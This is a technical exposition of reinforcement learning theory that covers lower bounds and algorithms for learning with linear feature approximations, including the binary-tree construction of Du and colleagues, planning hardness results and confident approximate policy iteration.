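A hidden reward is harder to find when decisions come in sequence, because the number of possible paths multiplies with each decision. A learner that chooses between left and right 29 times in a row has 537 million paths to search, whereas a bandit would need 537 million actions to have as many options. Du and colleagues used this growth to prove lower bounds in a paper they posted in 2019 and published in 2020. They showed that a learner may have to try a large share of the paths even if its features closely approximate the values of every policy.

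### A tree with one rewarding leaf

The states form a binary tree with H levels, which has 2^(H−1) leaves and 2^H − 1 states in total. Each episode starts at the root, and the learner makes H − 1 moves, each going left or right to a state one level down. The move into one particular leaf has reward 1, and every other move has reward 0. Transitions and rewards are deterministic.

With H = 3, the tree has four leaves. If the third from the left has the reward of 1, the best path is right, then left. The two moves on this path each have an optimal Q-value of 1, and the other four moves in the tree have a Q-value of 0.

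The same pattern holds for trees of any size. On each level, exactly one move stays on the path to the winning leaf. For any policy, the Q-value of that move is the probability that the policy then completes the path, which is 0 or 1 if the policy is deterministic. The Q-values of all other moves on the level are zero.

Suppose the learner must return a policy within 1/2 of the best and may fail with probability at most 10%. The policy must then reach the winning leaf at least half the time, so the learner must find that leaf. As in the bandit search, a failed trial rules out only the leaf just tried. If every leaf is equally likely to be the winner, a search that covers fewer than 90% of the leaves fails too often. The learner therefore needs up to 0.9 · 2^(H−1) trials, although on average it stops after trying about half the leaves.

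### Features that fit the values of every policy

The features use the nearly perpendicular vectors from the bandit lower bound. Each state s gets a unit vector p(s) with d/2 entries, and the inner product of any two of these vectors is at most ε in absolute value. The feature vector for going left at s is p(s) followed by d/2 zeros, and the one for going right is d/2 zeros followed by p(s).

Take any policy and any level. Let q be the policy's Q-value at the winning move on that level, and let the coefficients be q times the features of that move. The predictions are then as follows:

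- at the winning move, the prediction is exactly q;
- at a move in the same direction from another state, the prediction is at most ε in absolute value, and the true value is 0;
- at a move in the opposite direction, the prediction is exactly 0, which is correct.

The Q-function of every policy is therefore linear to within ε, whichever leaf has the reward. The same features work for every leaf, so the learner cannot use them to tell which leaf it is.

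Random vectors are close enough to perpendicular for the construction when the number of features d is at least (16 ln 2)·H/ε², or about 11H/ε². For H = 30 and ε = 0.1, that is 33,272 features for over a billion state-action pairs. The learner may then need 483 million episodes, which take about five and a half days at a thousand per second. With H = 50, the construction needs 55,452 features, and the search takes about 16,000 years at the same speed.

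### The theorem and its threshold

Theorem 4.1 of Du and colleagues puts this in general form. With two actions, there are problems in which the Q-functions of all policies are linear to within ε, yet any algorithm that returns a 1/2-optimal policy with probability 0.9 needs a number of trajectories of order

min{ |S|, 2ᴴ, exp(dε²/16) },

where |S| is the number of states. With more than two actions, 2ᴴ becomes the number of actions to the power H.

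Each of the three terms limits the size of the search. A learner never has to look in more places than there are states, or try more action sequences than exist. The third term is the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that the construction can count on in d dimensions. It reaches 2ᴴ when dε²/16 = H ln 2, which gives

ε = √(16 ln 2 · H/d) ≈ 3.3·√(H/d).

Du and colleagues write this threshold, without the constant, as √(H/d). If the error is smaller, the same number of features allows only a shorter tree. With 33,272 features, an error of 0.08 allows 19 levels and gives a lower bound of 236,000 trials. An error of 0.05 allows 7 levels and gives a lower bound of 58 trials, compared with 483 million at twice that error.

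The threshold above assumes random vectors, and more carefully chosen features lower it. A Kerdock code with 16,384 features gives 2²⁷ vectors whose inner products are at most 1/128, which is one vector for each move into a leaf of a tree with 28 levels. The higher levels can reuse the same vectors because each level has its own coefficients. Scaling the coefficients by 128/129 spreads the error evenly, so every value is linear to within 1/129, or about 0.008. The learner still needs about 121 million trials, although the formula above puts the threshold for this tree at 0.14. An error below √(H/d) therefore does not rule out the need for exponentially many trials. The rank argument for bandits shows that hiding a single reward of 1 remains possible at this scale until ε falls below about 1/√d.

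### The tree as a bandit

We can treat each path through the tree as one action. The learner already knows where each move leads, and every reward before the last is zero, so an episode reveals only the final reward. The tree is therefore a bandit with 2^(H−1) actions, and each action has the features of its path's last move. Van Roy and Dong call this bandit problem, a needle-in-a-haystack search, the cornerstone of the analysis.

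This also explains the H in the threshold. Hiding one rewarding action among k takes a number of features proportional to (log k)/ε², and here log k is proportional to H. The horizon matters only because each additional step multiplies the number of options, not because errors build up from one step to the next.

If the winning leaf gives a reward of Δ instead of 1, the values, the errors and the threshold are all multiplied by Δ. *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) accordingly interprets the result as a threshold of Δ√(H/d), taking Δ = 1/2 from the accuracy in the theorem. With H = 1, this becomes the Δ/√d threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for contextual bandits.

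### Conditions that do not help, and some that do

The lower bound holds even if the learner knows the whole tree and only the reward is unknown. Du and colleagues conclude that the difficulty isn't exploration in the usual sense of finding out how to reach distant states. A simulator lets the learner jump straight to the last move, which saves 28 of the 29 steps in each trial, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials.

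The tree is hard even though its rewards and transitions are noiseless, its features fit every policy and not only the best one, and the gap between the right move and the wrong one is 1, the largest possible. Replacing the linear model with a neural network that includes linear functions as a special case does not help, because the tree is still among the problems it must solve. The construction also does not need specially chosen vectors. With H = 30, randomly drawn features fail to produce a hard problem with probability below one in 10¹⁸.

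Ordinary prediction is easy here. A model that predicts zero for every move on the last level is wrong at one move in 537 million, so its average squared error is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. On data from random play, it would almost certainly make no errors. Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch of distributions. The learner could fit the values well wherever it had enough data, but the states it needs data from are unknown.

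Some changes to the problem do make it easy:

- **Shared states.** In the tree, every path ends in its own state. If a robot can be in 10,000 places at each of 30 steps, there are only 300,000 combinations of place and time to check, however many routes connect them.
- **Rewards along the way.** If each correct move paid 1/29, every failed trial would reveal at least one more correct move, and the learner would need at most 30 trials. Du and colleagues themselves suggest that assumptions about the rewards could be crucial.
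- **Sparse coefficients.** The coefficients in the tree use half of all the features at once. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) assumes instead that only a few of them are nonzero, and only for the optimal Q-function. For a fixed number of nonzero coefficients, its algorithm finds a policy with a loss of order Hε using a number of samples polynomial in d and H. A lower bound in the same paper matches this loss up to logarithms.
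- **Exact linearity without randomness.** Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that a polynomial number of trials is enough if the optimal values are exactly linear and the system is deterministic. Exact linearity alone does not suffice, as Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*.

### Approximately linear transitions

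A learner could use the features to model the transitions instead of the values. Theorem 4.2 gives the same lower bound for problems in which every transition probability and every mean reward is within ε of a linear function of the features.

The proof uses the same tree and features. The coefficients for predicting the probability of landing in a state s′ are the features of the one move that leads to s′. The prediction is 1 for that move and at most ε in absolute value for every other move, where the true probability is 0.

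The Q-functions remain approximately linear only because at most one state on each level has a value above zero, so only one of the errors in the transition probabilities counts. With H = 30 and random features, a typical error in one of these probabilities is about 0.006. But a move into the last level has errors at about 268 million leaves, and their absolute values add up to roughly 1.7 million, whereas two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total.

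If the total error of each move has to be small, this tree no longer works as a hard example. The transition table for the last step is an identity matrix, with one row per move and one column per leaf. If the errors in each row add up to less than 1, every diagonal entry of the approximate table is larger than all the other entries of its row combined, so the table has full rank. The learner would then need at least 2²⁹ features, one for every move.

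The entry-by-entry measure is also too lenient in other problems. If each move leads to one of a billion states with equal probability, a model that assigns every state zero probability is off by only one in a billion in each entry. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be weak, and note that algorithms by Yang and Wang and by Jin and colleagues need only polynomially many samples when the total error is small. Theorem 4.2 is therefore mainly a reason to avoid measuring a transition model's error entry by entry, rather than evidence against learning such a model.

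### Exactly linear policies

A third approach is to look for a good policy directly. A linear policy scores each action by a weighted sum of its features and takes the one with the highest score. In the tree, a single feature, +1 for left and −1 for right, is enough to represent the best policy exactly, with a positive or negative coefficient at each level. The learner still has to search all the leaves, because the coefficients can represent any sequence of moves.

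Theorem 4.3 shows that the exponential lower bound still holds when the best action wins by a clear margin in every state. An algorithm that returns a 1/4-optimal policy with probability 0.9 needs on the order of min{2ᴴ, 2ᵈ} trajectories. In this version every leaf has a positive reward, so that the best action is unique in every state. With H = 3, the four leaves have rewards 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, except that one of them has reward 1 instead. A learner that follows the ordinary rewards gets 1/2, but a 1/4-optimal policy must get at least 3/4.

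The learner no longer needs exponentially many samples if it can watch an expert. In the first tree, one demonstration shows the path to the winning leaf. Du and colleagues note that, for linear policies in general, imitating an expert takes only polynomially many demonstrations.

### Whether a good representation is enough

Du and colleagues conclude that a good representation is not sufficient for efficient learning unless it is accurate enough to pass "certain hard thresholds". Van Roy and Dong's reply applies here too, because that many features can achieve an error of this size without containing any information about the rewards.

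The lower and upper bounds are consistent because they apply to different sizes of ε. With 33,272 features and a 30-level tree, a learner given random feature vectors must search the whole tree at ε = 0.1, while Van Roy and Dong's algorithm guarantees a loss of at most 1/4 when ε is below about 0.00005. The design-based method of Lattimore and colleagues, applied to the tree as a bandit, guarantees a loss below 1/2 after about 312,000 trials if ε is below about 0.001. At ε = 0.1 it guarantees only a loss of at most 52, which is uninformative because the best possible reward is 1.

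They disagree about which of these cases resembles practice. Du and colleagues point to modern neural networks, whose last layer often supplies the features and can be very wide. The table shows how the threshold falls as the number of features grows, for H = 30.

| Features | Error at which random features force the full search |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.81 |
| 4,096 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.058 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 |

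In the last row, with a million features, an error of 2% sounds small but is still above the threshold. Van Roy and Dong would instead argue that with so many features, that error is easy to get without learning anything about the problem, so the designer should demand a much smaller one.

The reply seems right on this point, but the problem remains. Above the threshold, a designer who knows only ε and d cannot tell useful features from useless ones. The Kerdock tree also shows that features can be useless at a much smaller error than random features are. Lattimore and colleagues take a position between the two. They hold that good representations are sufficient if and only if one accepts that the error can grow by a factor of √d, and in reinforcement learning they find a further factor that depends on the horizon.

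Uninformative features can only fit this well because the rewards are so rare. Suppose that each leaf of the 30-level tree had reward 1 or 0 according to a coin flip. Then, except with negligible probability, no linear function of 33,272 features would have error below 1/2 at every leaf, because there are far more reward patterns than such functions can match. But the learner would not need the features, since it would find a leaf with reward 1 after two trials on average. The theorem is therefore most relevant to tasks where success is rare and nothing before the end shows whether the learner is on the right path.

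Neither paper measured ε for a trained system, which would require checking every state and action. Du and colleagues mention that the deep Q-network, a well-known game-playing method, needs millions of samples for some Atari games, but this doesn't establish that approximation error is the reason.

### Learning with policy classes

Later work has asked what a learner can achieve with no assumption about values. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) cites the results of Du and colleagues and of Lattimore and colleagues as cases where even mild misspecification can invalidate a guarantee. Li's learner tries to match the best policy in a given set, which may not be a good policy.

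The difficulty then depends on what Li calls the spanning capacity of the set, which is the largest number of different state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any deterministic problem. A reward hidden at one of these pairs takes about that many trials to find. Li proves that the spanning capacity also determines, up to polynomial factors in the other quantities, how many samples are enough for a learner with a simulator.

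Linear policies do badly by this measure, even with two features and the same coefficients at every step. The branching states of the tree can be numbered as in a binary search, with the middle number at the root, smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right. A policy with threshold t goes right whenever t is above the current state's number, so it ends at the leaf where a search for t would end. This rule is linear in two features, the state's number and a constant. With 29 moves, there are 537 million leaves, each reached by a different threshold, and the learner has to search them all. The example of Du and colleagues needed only one feature, but it used a separate coefficient for every level. Li's version avoids this, but it has almost no margin between the two actions in many states, so it does not replace Theorem 4.3.

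Some other sets of policies are much easier to search. If every policy follows the same default rule except at a single state, the policies can reach only 30 leaves of the 30-level tree, and a learner can find the best of those leaves in 30 trials. The guarantee is weak, though, because the winning leaf is probably not among the 30.

Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee efficient learning. Li constructs a set of policies for which a learner that can only play episodes from the start needs a number of trials that grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity. So knowing the transitions, which made no difference in the tree, can matter a great deal in other problems.

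## Reinforcement learning when the optimal values are exactly linear

The tree of Du and colleagues relies on a linear model that is slightly wrong. They left open the case where only the optimal Q-function, Q*, is exactly linear (ε = 0). Q* gives the expected total reward from taking an action and then acting optimally. A learner that knew Q* could act perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest value.

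Exactly linear values make a bandit easy to learn, but a problem with many steps can still be hard when its optimal values are exactly linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that the number of trials needed can be exponential in the smaller of d and H, even for a learner with a simulator.

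### How estimation error becomes approximation error

A learner observes Q* directly only at the last step. At earlier steps it sees the immediate reward and the next state, and it has to add its own estimate of the next state's value to the reward.

Least-squares value iteration is the standard method in this setting, and it works backwards from the last step. At that step, Q* is the mean reward, which is exactly linear. If noise shifts the averaged rewards by at most β, a fit on a near-optimal design shifts every prediction by at most β√(2d). At the second-to-last step, the learner fits the immediate reward plus the highest predicted value in the next state. Errors in the last step's predictions carry into these targets, so the targets are no longer exactly linear. The learner now faces a misspecified bandit in which ε is its own estimation error, and least squares amplifies that error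 again.

Weisz and colleagues show that the error grows by a factor of at most 2 + √(2d) per step. With 100 features, this factor is about 16, so the error can grow 1.1 million times over five steps. To keep the final error below 0.1, β must then be about 10⁻⁷, which takes more than 10¹⁴ plays of each action in the design. This calculation covers only one method, but their lower bound implies that no method can avoid exponential growth on every problem.

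### A hard problem in steps

The simplest hard problem is the one Wang and colleagues built in 2021 for a learner without a simulator. We can picture it as a building in which every room has one door for each room, including itself. The learner starts in a random room.

1. Each number j has a vector vⱼ of length 1 with d entries. The inner product of any two different vectors lies between −1/6 and 1/6.
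2. Door j in room i leads to room j with probability p = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ + 1/3, and otherwise out of the building. This probability is between 1/6 and 1/2. Opening the door costs p/3.
3. One number, w, marks the winning door. In any room i other than w, it pays ⟨vᵢ, v_w⟩ + 1/3, and the learner leaves the building.
4. Door i in room i pays 1/8, and the learner leaves.
5. At the last step there is no next room, and any door j other than the room's own pays p⟨vⱼ, v_w⟩.

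Outside the building there is nothing left to earn. The best choice in every room is door w, so room j is worth ⟨vⱼ, v_w⟩ + 1/3 to a learner that knows w. The Q* value of a losing door is the cost of opening it plus p times the value of the next room:

−p/3 + p(⟨vⱼ, v_w⟩ + 1/3) = p⟨vⱼ, v_w⟩.

The cost cancels the part of the next room's value that does not depend on w, leaving a linear function of the known features p·vⱼ with unknown coefficients v_w. The formula also gives the right value for door w, because ⟨v_w, v_w⟩ = 1. One extra feature represents the doors with reward 1/8, so Q* is exactly linear in d + 1 features, which are the same whichever door wins.

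The penalty for opening a losing door and the chance of then reaching the next room depend only on the two room numbers, so they give no information about w. The learner can get that information only by opening door w or by still being in the building at the last step. After each losing door, it stays in the building with probability at most 1/2. With H = 30, its chance of reaching the last step using only losing doors is therefore at most 1 in 537 million per episode.

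With a million rooms, random vectors need 3,979 entries. The learner opens fewer than two doors per episode on average, so after 250,000 episodes it has at most about a 50% chance of having found door w. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, getting within 0.05 of the best policy takes a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H.

Having a clearly best door in every room does not help. Door w has value at least 1/6, the room's own door has value 1/8, and any other door has value at most 1/12, so the gap between the best and second-best doors is at least 1/24 in every room.

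### What a simulator changes

A simulator makes this problem easy because the learner can start at the last step, where the rewards are noiseless and exactly linear in v_w. The learner can then determine all the coefficients with 3,980 well-chosen queries.

More generally, with a simulator and a clear gap, a polynomial number of samples is enough. Once the estimates at a step have errors smaller than half the gap, the action with the highest estimate is the best action. To estimate values at the step before, the learner can try an action, follow these best actions from then on, and record the total reward. The mean of that total is exactly Q*, so estimation errors do not pass from later steps to earlier ones.

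The 2020 problem of Weisz and colleagues is hard even for a learner with a simulator, because the gap between the best action and the others is tiny at the last step. The states form a tree, every state has the same set of actions, and the same action is best in all of them. The best action pays a large reward at the first step, but this reward shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each step down the tree. At the last step, the other actions pay 1 with a very small probability, and a learner that hasn't played the best action can learn about it only from these payments. All other rewards and all moves between states are deterministic.

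For example, with 11,054 features, a million actions and nine steps, a losing action at the last step gives a reward of 1 at most once in 2.3 million plays. The proof then shows that a learner needs at least 70,000 queries on average in the worst case to keep its loss below 0.07. With about 22,000 features and 18 steps, the lower bound is 70 billion queries. The features still fit Q* exactly, and the best action at the first step beats the others by at least 1/4.

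### Few actions

Both of these problems have a number of actions exponential in d. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz and Amortila, 2021) shows that far fewer actions can make the problem tractable. It assumes that the optimal state value V* is linear, where V*(s) is the highest Q* value in state s. Its algorithm, TensorPlan, needs a number of simulator queries polynomial in (dH/δ)ᴬ for A actions and a loss of δ, which is polynomial in d, H and 1/δ when A is fixed.

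The number of actions, A, appears as an exponent because the learner does not know which action is best. In every state, the value must equal the reward plus the next value for at least one action, so the differences between the two sides, multiplied over all actions, must give zero. This product is a polynomial of degree A in the d unknown coefficients, so it can have on the order of dᴬ terms. With d = H = 10 and δ = 0.1, (dH/δ)ᴬ is a million for two actions and 10¹⁵ for five.

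The exponential dependence returns with only a moderate number of actions. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) proved that about min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions are enough to force exponentially many queries, even with a simulator and deterministic transitions. In their problem, the learner must guess a hidden list of p plus and minus signs. The optimal value is a degree-four polynomial in these signs, so about p⁴ features make it exactly linear, or 160,000 features for 20 signs.

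This also rules out the natural trick of choosing an action from a large set one binary digit at a time. The extra steps create new states, and the learner has no features for them.

In the same paper, Weisz and colleagues extended TensorPlan to linear Q* with deterministic moves and random rewards. They left open the case of linear Q* with random moves and a fixed number of actions.

### Conditions that stop the error from growing

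Wen and Van Roy's 2013 result avoids the growth in error because the transitions and rewards are both deterministic, so there is no estimation error to amplify. Weisz and colleagues sketch a short argument for it. Either the data already determine Q*, or another run provides a new linear equation and reduces the number of unknown directions by one. The random rewards at the end of the 2020 problem are therefore essential to its difficulty. If the losing actions always gave their small average rewards, about d queries would reveal the coefficients.

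Another sufficient condition is that the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear. The learner can then fix a policy, run it from well-chosen starting points and fit the total rewards. The mean total is linear in the features, so the only error is noise, which averages out. Errors from the previous round affect which policy the learner evaluates, but not the accuracy of the evaluation. If only Q* is linear, this argument fails because the mean total under an imperfect policy follows a different function, which the features may not fit.

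The same condition is enough without a simulator, although the argument is harder. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) shows that an MDP that meets this condition differs from a linear MDP only in having states where all actions have nearly equal values under every policy. For example, a robot might be in a lift that goes to the same floor whichever button it presses. If the learner follows any fixed rule in these states and treats them as skipped, the remaining problem is a linear MDP. The paper's algorithm learns which states to skip while it solves the remaining problem, and it needs polynomially many episodes.

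In a linear MDP, the average of any function of the next state is linear in the features. So even when the learner's estimates of later values are imperfect, the targets it builds from them are exactly linear on average. Errors in the estimates carry over to earlier steps but do not create an approximation error there.

In 2021, Du and other colleagues showed that the number of samples also stays polynomial, whatever the number of actions, if both Q* and V* are linear. Q* equals the reward plus the average of V* in the next state, so every trial gives a noisy linear equation in the unknown coefficients. Both functions must be linear in all states. If they are linear only in the states that the learner can reach, the 2021 lower bound of Weisz and colleagues applies again, since finding out which states are reachable can take exponentially many queries.

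For a learner with a clear gap but no simulator, Wang and colleagues add a condition on how losses are spread across episodes. At each step, the average squared loss of any policy must be at most a constant times the square of its average loss. If a loss occurs in a fraction q of episodes, the constant must be at least 1/q. For a learner that never finds door w, losses at step 30 occur in at most one episode in 537 million, so the building violates the condition for any constant below 537 million. When the condition holds, their algorithm needs polynomially many episodes, and their bound does not depend on the number of actions.

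### Enough data, but too much computation

A learner may have enough data to determine the best policy and still be unable to compute it in a reasonable time. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that this happens even when Q* and V* are both exactly linear, the moves are deterministic and there are only two actions. Polynomially many samples are enough, but no polynomial-time algorithm can get within 1/4 of the best value unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

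Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a decision process. The puzzle is to find true or false values for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause combines three variables or their negations with "or". Each state is an assignment of values, and the learner sees a clause that the assignment violates. Its three actions each flip one variable in that clause. The solution satisfies the clause, so it differs from the current assignment in at least one of the three variables, and at least one action leads closer to it. (A small tree of binary choices replaces the three actions in the version with two.)

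Reaching the solution gives a large reward. If time runs out first, the learner can still receive a reward, and its small expected value keeps Q* and V* exactly linear, as in the 2020 lower bound for samples. But this reward is so unlikely that a polynomial-time learner will almost certainly see only zeros, so a polynomial-time algorithm that found a good policy would also solve the puzzle. If the rewards were not random, the method of Wen and Van Roy would apply.

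The randomised exponential time hypothesis is a stronger assumption, which states that no randomised algorithm can solve such puzzles in time less than exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) raised the computational lower bound to exponential in the number of features and the horizon in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

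Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, asked whether the problem becomes easier when many but not all policies have linear values. The learner has a simulator and must do nearly as well as the best policy in a given set, where every policy has an exactly linear Q-function. For linear policies, which take the highest-scoring action, getting within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that rise with the score, the running time must be exponential in roughly d^(1/3) under the same hypothesis. The problem could still be easy for other kinds of policy set.

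The table shows where the main cases stood in late 2025. "Polynomial" in the fourth row assumes that the number of actions is fixed.

| Exactly linear | Further conditions | Samples | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | Simulator | Exponential | No |
| Q* | Clear gap, no simulator | Exponential | No |
| Q* | Deterministic moves and rewards | Polynomial | Yes |
| V* | Few actions, simulator | Polynomial | No, unless NP = RP |
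| Q* and V* in all states | Features known in advance | Polynomial | No, unless NP = RP |
| Q-functions of all policies | Simulator | Polynomial | Yes |
| Q-functions of all policies | No simulator | Polynomial | Not the 2023 algorithm |
| Rewards and transitions | No simulator | Polynomial | Yes |

The computational lower bounds are worst cases built from logic puzzles, and they don't show that problems in practice are this hard.

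### Consequences for approximation error

In a bandit with ε = 0, the loss per decision falls to zero at a reasonable rate as data accumulate, but ε = 0 for Q* does not guarantee this when decisions run over many steps. Features that fit the optimal values perfectly may still not fit the values of the imperfect policies that a learner goes through on its way to the best one. A designer therefore has to know which functions the features fit, as well as how closely.

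When the linear model is only approximate, the effect of the error ε also depends on which linearity assumption is relaxed. For the setting with few actions, Weisz and colleagues note that polynomially many queries can reduce the loss to ε^(1/A) times a polynomial in d and H, where A is the number of actions. With ε = 0.0001, ε^(1/A) is 0.01 for two actions and 0.1 for four. Halving ε with four actions lowers the guaranteed loss by only 16%, and the ratio of this loss to ε grows without limit as ε shrinks. This guarantee is far weaker than the ε√d that least squares achieves in a bandit, though it comes from one method and a better algorithm might lose less.

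## Reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate an approximate linear model

Guarantees are much stronger when the features fit the Q-function of every policy to within ε, not only that of the optimal policy. A learner with a simulator can then keep its loss proportional to ε√d, multiplied by a factor that depends on the horizon.

### Policy iteration with a simulator

Policy iteration is an old method for solving a decision process. It computes the Q-function of the current policy, switches to the action with the highest value in every state, and repeats. Lattimore and colleagues replaced the exact Q-function with an estimate from the features:

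1. Compute a near-optimal design over the features of all state-action pairs. The pairs that it samples form the core set.
2. From each pair in the core set, run the current policy m times for n steps and average the discounted total rewards. Each run is a roll-out.
3. Fit least squares to these averages, using the weights of the design. The fit gives an estimate for every state-action pair.
4. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state, and go back to step 2.

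The learner computes the design only once, because the features stay the same when the policy changes. After about log(1/(ε√d))/(1 − γ) rounds, the policy is within a constant times

ε√d/(1 − γ)²

of optimal in every state. Up to logarithms, the method takes d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples, however many states and actions there are. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of rounds and another from the length of the roll-outs. The other two come from noise, since a total reward can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) and the learner wants its average to within ε.

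The proof follows the error through the rounds. Each average is within 2ε of the true value, with ε allowed for noise and ε for the rewards after the roll-out stops. By the least-squares bound for noisy answers, every estimate is then within

δ = ε + 3ε√(2d)

of the current policy's Q-function. Repeated over many rounds, errors of this size leave that Q-function up to 2δ/(1 − γ) away from the optimal one, so the estimates are within 3δ/(1 − γ) of it. A policy that acts on estimates with error e can lose 2e at every step, or 2e/(1 − γ) in total. The loss is therefore at most 6δ/(1 − γ)², plus a term that vanishes with more rounds.

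When d = 100, ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10, and the constants from the proof guarantee a loss of at most 2.7. Once ε exceeds about 0.0004, the bound is above 10 and therefore uninformative. The theorem's settings also require 80 billion roll-outs from each core pair in each round, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples altogether. The theorem sets m and n from ε, but a learner that does not know ε can use a target accuracy ω instead. The noise then adds a term proportional to ω√d to the loss bound, and the rest of the bound stays the same.

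### Switching only when the estimates are clear

*Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) reduced the factor 1/(1 − γ)² to 1/(1 − γ) by changing the policy update. Lattimore and colleagues had believed that 1/(1 − γ)² could not be improved.

The original step acts on differences smaller than the error in the estimates. Suppose γ = 0.99, and in every state action A pays 0.5, action B pays 0.481, and both lead to the same next state. The current policy always plays A. If the estimates are off by up to 0.01, B can appear to be 0.001 better than A everywhere. The greedy step then switches to B in every state and loses 0.019 at each of about 100 steps, so an estimation error of 0.01 causes a total loss of 1.9.

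The cautious rule switches only if the new action's estimate exceeds the current action's by more than 2ω, where ω bounds the error of each estimate. In the example it requires a lead of more than 0.02, so it keeps A. When it switches, the new action is truly better under the current policy, and a policy that changes only in this way never gets worse in any state.

This changes how errors add up. Let Δ be the largest loss of the current policy in any state. After a greedy update, the new policy can be worse than the old one by 2ω/(1 − γ), and the best bound from this argument is

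new loss ≤ 2ω/(1 − γ) + γΔ,

which settles at 2ω/(1 − γ)². With the cautious rule, an action it passes over is at most 4ω better than the one it keeps, because the estimated lead is at most 2ω and each of the two estimates is off by at most ω. The later steps are no worse than under the old policy, so

new loss ≤ 4ω + γΔ,

and this settles at 4ω/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.01, the first limit is 200, which says nothing when total rewards cannot exceed 100. The second is 4.

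Both papers assume that the features fit the Q-functions of all policies to within ε. The 2020 version of Lattimore and colleagues' theorem covers every state but assumes that the learner can sample any state. Weisz and colleagues' planner guarantees a good policy only from a given starting state, but it needs only a simulator that can return to states it has already visited. Weisz and colleagues also assume a known bound on the length of the coefficient vector.

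The better horizon factor does not depend on these differences, however. The cautious rule requires only estimates accurate to δ everywhere, which an optimal design provides when there is a simulator for any state. Replacing step 4 of Lattimore and colleagues' method with the cautious rule therefore gives a loss of at most 5δ/(1 − γ) in every state, under their assumptions. In the example with γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss falls from 2.7 to 0.22. Their belief about the horizon factor was therefore mistaken, at least for this problem.

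Earlier work had already achieved a loss proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Scherrer and Lesner did so in 2012 by combining the policies from all successive rounds into one that changes with time. But the features may fit the values of time-varying policies much less well than the values of ordinary policies, so ε could be far larger. Yin and colleagues published a planner in 2022 with the loss ε√d/(1 − γ), but it evaluates so many policies that it needs about d/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁵) queries. The method of Weisz and colleagues needs d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), which is 100,000 times fewer when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, up to logarithmic factors.

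The remaining factor is unavoidable. Consider a process with a single state, where the learner faces the same bandit at every step. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus a constant that does not depend on the action, so with one extra constant feature, the features fit the Q-functions as well as they fit the rewards. With the Kerdock features, a learner that has not found the hidden action loses 33ε per step, or a discounted total of 3,300ε when γ = 0.99. Weisz and colleagues proved more generally that any planner that guarantees a loss well below ε√d/(1 − γ) needs exponentially many queries for some problems, even if it can query a simulator at any state. Their paper leaves open how the number of queries must grow with the horizon.

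### Planning without a list of the states

The optimal design requires the features of every state-action pair in advance, and nobody can list them all for a game or a traffic simulator. But such programs can usually save a state and return to it, and Weisz and colleagues assume this kind of simulator.

Their planner builds its core set as it goes. A state-action pair is covered if its uncertainty w, computed from the core set, is at most 1. The planner first adds uncovered actions at the starting state, then runs roll-outs from the pairs in the set. If a roll-out reaches a state with an uncovered action, the planner stops it, adds that action to the set and continues from there. Each added pair points in a direction that the set covered poorly, so a determinant argument like the one for LinUCB limits the set to about d pairs, up to a logarithmic factor.

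The planner keeps a sequence of policies, each more accurate than the one before. It updates a policy only in covered states, and only by the cautious rule. It never has to measure the value of a core pair under the same policy twice, because the roll-outs stayed inside the states covered at the time, and later changes to that policy happen only outside those states. An earlier planner by Yin and colleagues restarted whenever it found a new direction, and needed about d times as many queries.

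The reduction in queries requires more computation. The final policy is defined recursively through all the earlier ones, so the learner has to store them and work through them at each decision. With d = 100, ten actions and γ = 0.99, one decision takes on the order of a billion arithmetic operations, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about a thousand for a policy given by a single list of coefficients. A billion operations per decision is acceptable for planning a factory schedule but not for steering a robot.

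Setting the algorithm's threshold for switching safely requires an upper bound on ε, even though ε is not an input and the theorem holds for any target accuracy ω. The argument that an update never makes the policy worse requires the threshold to cover the full error of the estimates, which in this setting includes about ε√d.

### Exploring without a simulator

A learner that can only play episodes from the start has to reach a state before it can learn about it. Jin and colleagues published the best-known method for this case, least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), in 2020. It applies the LinUCB idea at every step of the horizon.

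Before each episode, the algorithm runs least-squares value iteration on all its data so far. The target for each past visit is the reward plus the current estimate of the next state's value. The algorithm adds a bonus proportional to w to each fitted value, then estimates a state's value as the highest total over its actions. It caps these estimates at H, because no policy can collect a reward of more than one per step. Then it plays the episode, choosing the action with the highest fitted value plus bonus at each step.

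The analysis assumes an approximately linear MDP, in which the mean rewards are within ε of a linear function of the features. The transition probabilities from each state-action pair are also close to linear, with absolute errors that sum to at most ε over all next states. This is much stricter than allowing an error of up to ε in each probability, the condition under which the tree of Du and colleagues is hard.

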